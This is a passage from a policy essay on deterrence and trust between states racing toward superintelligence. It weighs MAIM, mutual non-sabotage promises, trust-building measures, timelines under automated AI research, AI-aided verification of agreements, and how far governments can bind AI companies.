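Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a promise alone would not satisfy Russia. But to prevent a strike, a promise only has to make waiting look better than attacking, which takes much less trust.

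*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which also depends on a promise. The leading state has a reason to stay behind a red line only if it believes its rival won't sabotage its AI project anyway. That promise is easier to check than one about how a state would use superintelligence, because the leader can see whether the sabotage stops.

Mazarr would start by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The two countries could also work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. As the United States gained new AI capabilities, it would avoid using them in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. He thinks there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, so his strategy relies mainly on resilience. The threat of retaliation would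 remain in the background, so that neither side expected to get away with an attack.

A trailing state that feared subjugation would have a strong reason to break a promise not to attack. Patell and Guest's measures would reduce that fear, making the promise easier to keep. In return, a leader that no longer expected sabotage would have less reason to hurry. A difficulty with Mazarr's plan is that he also wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind in AI. Because the United States already leads, this may look to Beijing much like racing.

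### Whether there would be time

The measures that would make a president's promise believable take much longer than announcing it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage notes that arms control agreements with serious verification took years of research and negotiation. On the 17-month path calculated earlier, a government that started work when the pace of research had doubled would have less than eight months before the pace had risen tenfold. In that time, the government could publish new rules for AI models and perhaps move some chips to existing data centres abroad. It probably could not develop new chip controls, replace much of its arsenal with active shields or pass a law on war powers.

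A fast loop of automated AI research would leave less time for elections to change the leading state's aims and for a rival to see how that state behaved when it had smaller advantages. For example, if American AI found a way into China's power grid, Washington could report the flaw to Beijing and help fix it.

How much a rival could learn from a leader's good behaviour depends on how tempted the leader was to misbehave. Suppose the rival initially sees a 40 percent chance that the leader is aggressive, and that a restrained leader always behaves well. If an aggressive leader would behave well 90 percent of the time, one good act lowers the rival's estimate only to 37.5 percent. If the temptation was strong enough that an aggressive leader would give in half the time, three good acts would lower it to about 8 percent. However, an aggressive leader that expected a much larger prize within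 months would try to behave well every time until then. Good behaviour is therefore most informative early, before either side expects a decisive advantage soon.

Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI itself could help countries make binding commitments. Brundage hopes that AI can help verify agreements, which would make fast progress less of an obstacle. But the leader would probably build the best tools, and its rival would have to trust them when it most feared deception. The two countries would do better to develop and test such tools together while their AI was still at a similar level.

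### Whether a government can bind its companies

The government would make the promise, but private companies do the research. Patell and Guest reply that the military would probably carry out any attack, and that it could buy the necessary AI from companies. They also expect that the government and the companies may become more closely linked. Rivals may assume that they already are. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google's DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore blame Washington for a company's project even if Washington had not approved it.

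Government contracts alone would not give Washington much control. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CSIS, Google invested $85 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, more than 400 times as much. A contract could restrict how the military uses the models it buys, but a company could still automate its own research and keep the results private. The promise would cover that work only if a law applied to internal models and inspectors could check them.

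Companies can also restrict the government. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that a recent dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about autonomous weapons. An American company's willingness to refuse its own military might reassure a rival, but only slightly if the Pentagon could buy a similar model elsewhere. A limit on military use would therefore have to apply to every leading developer.
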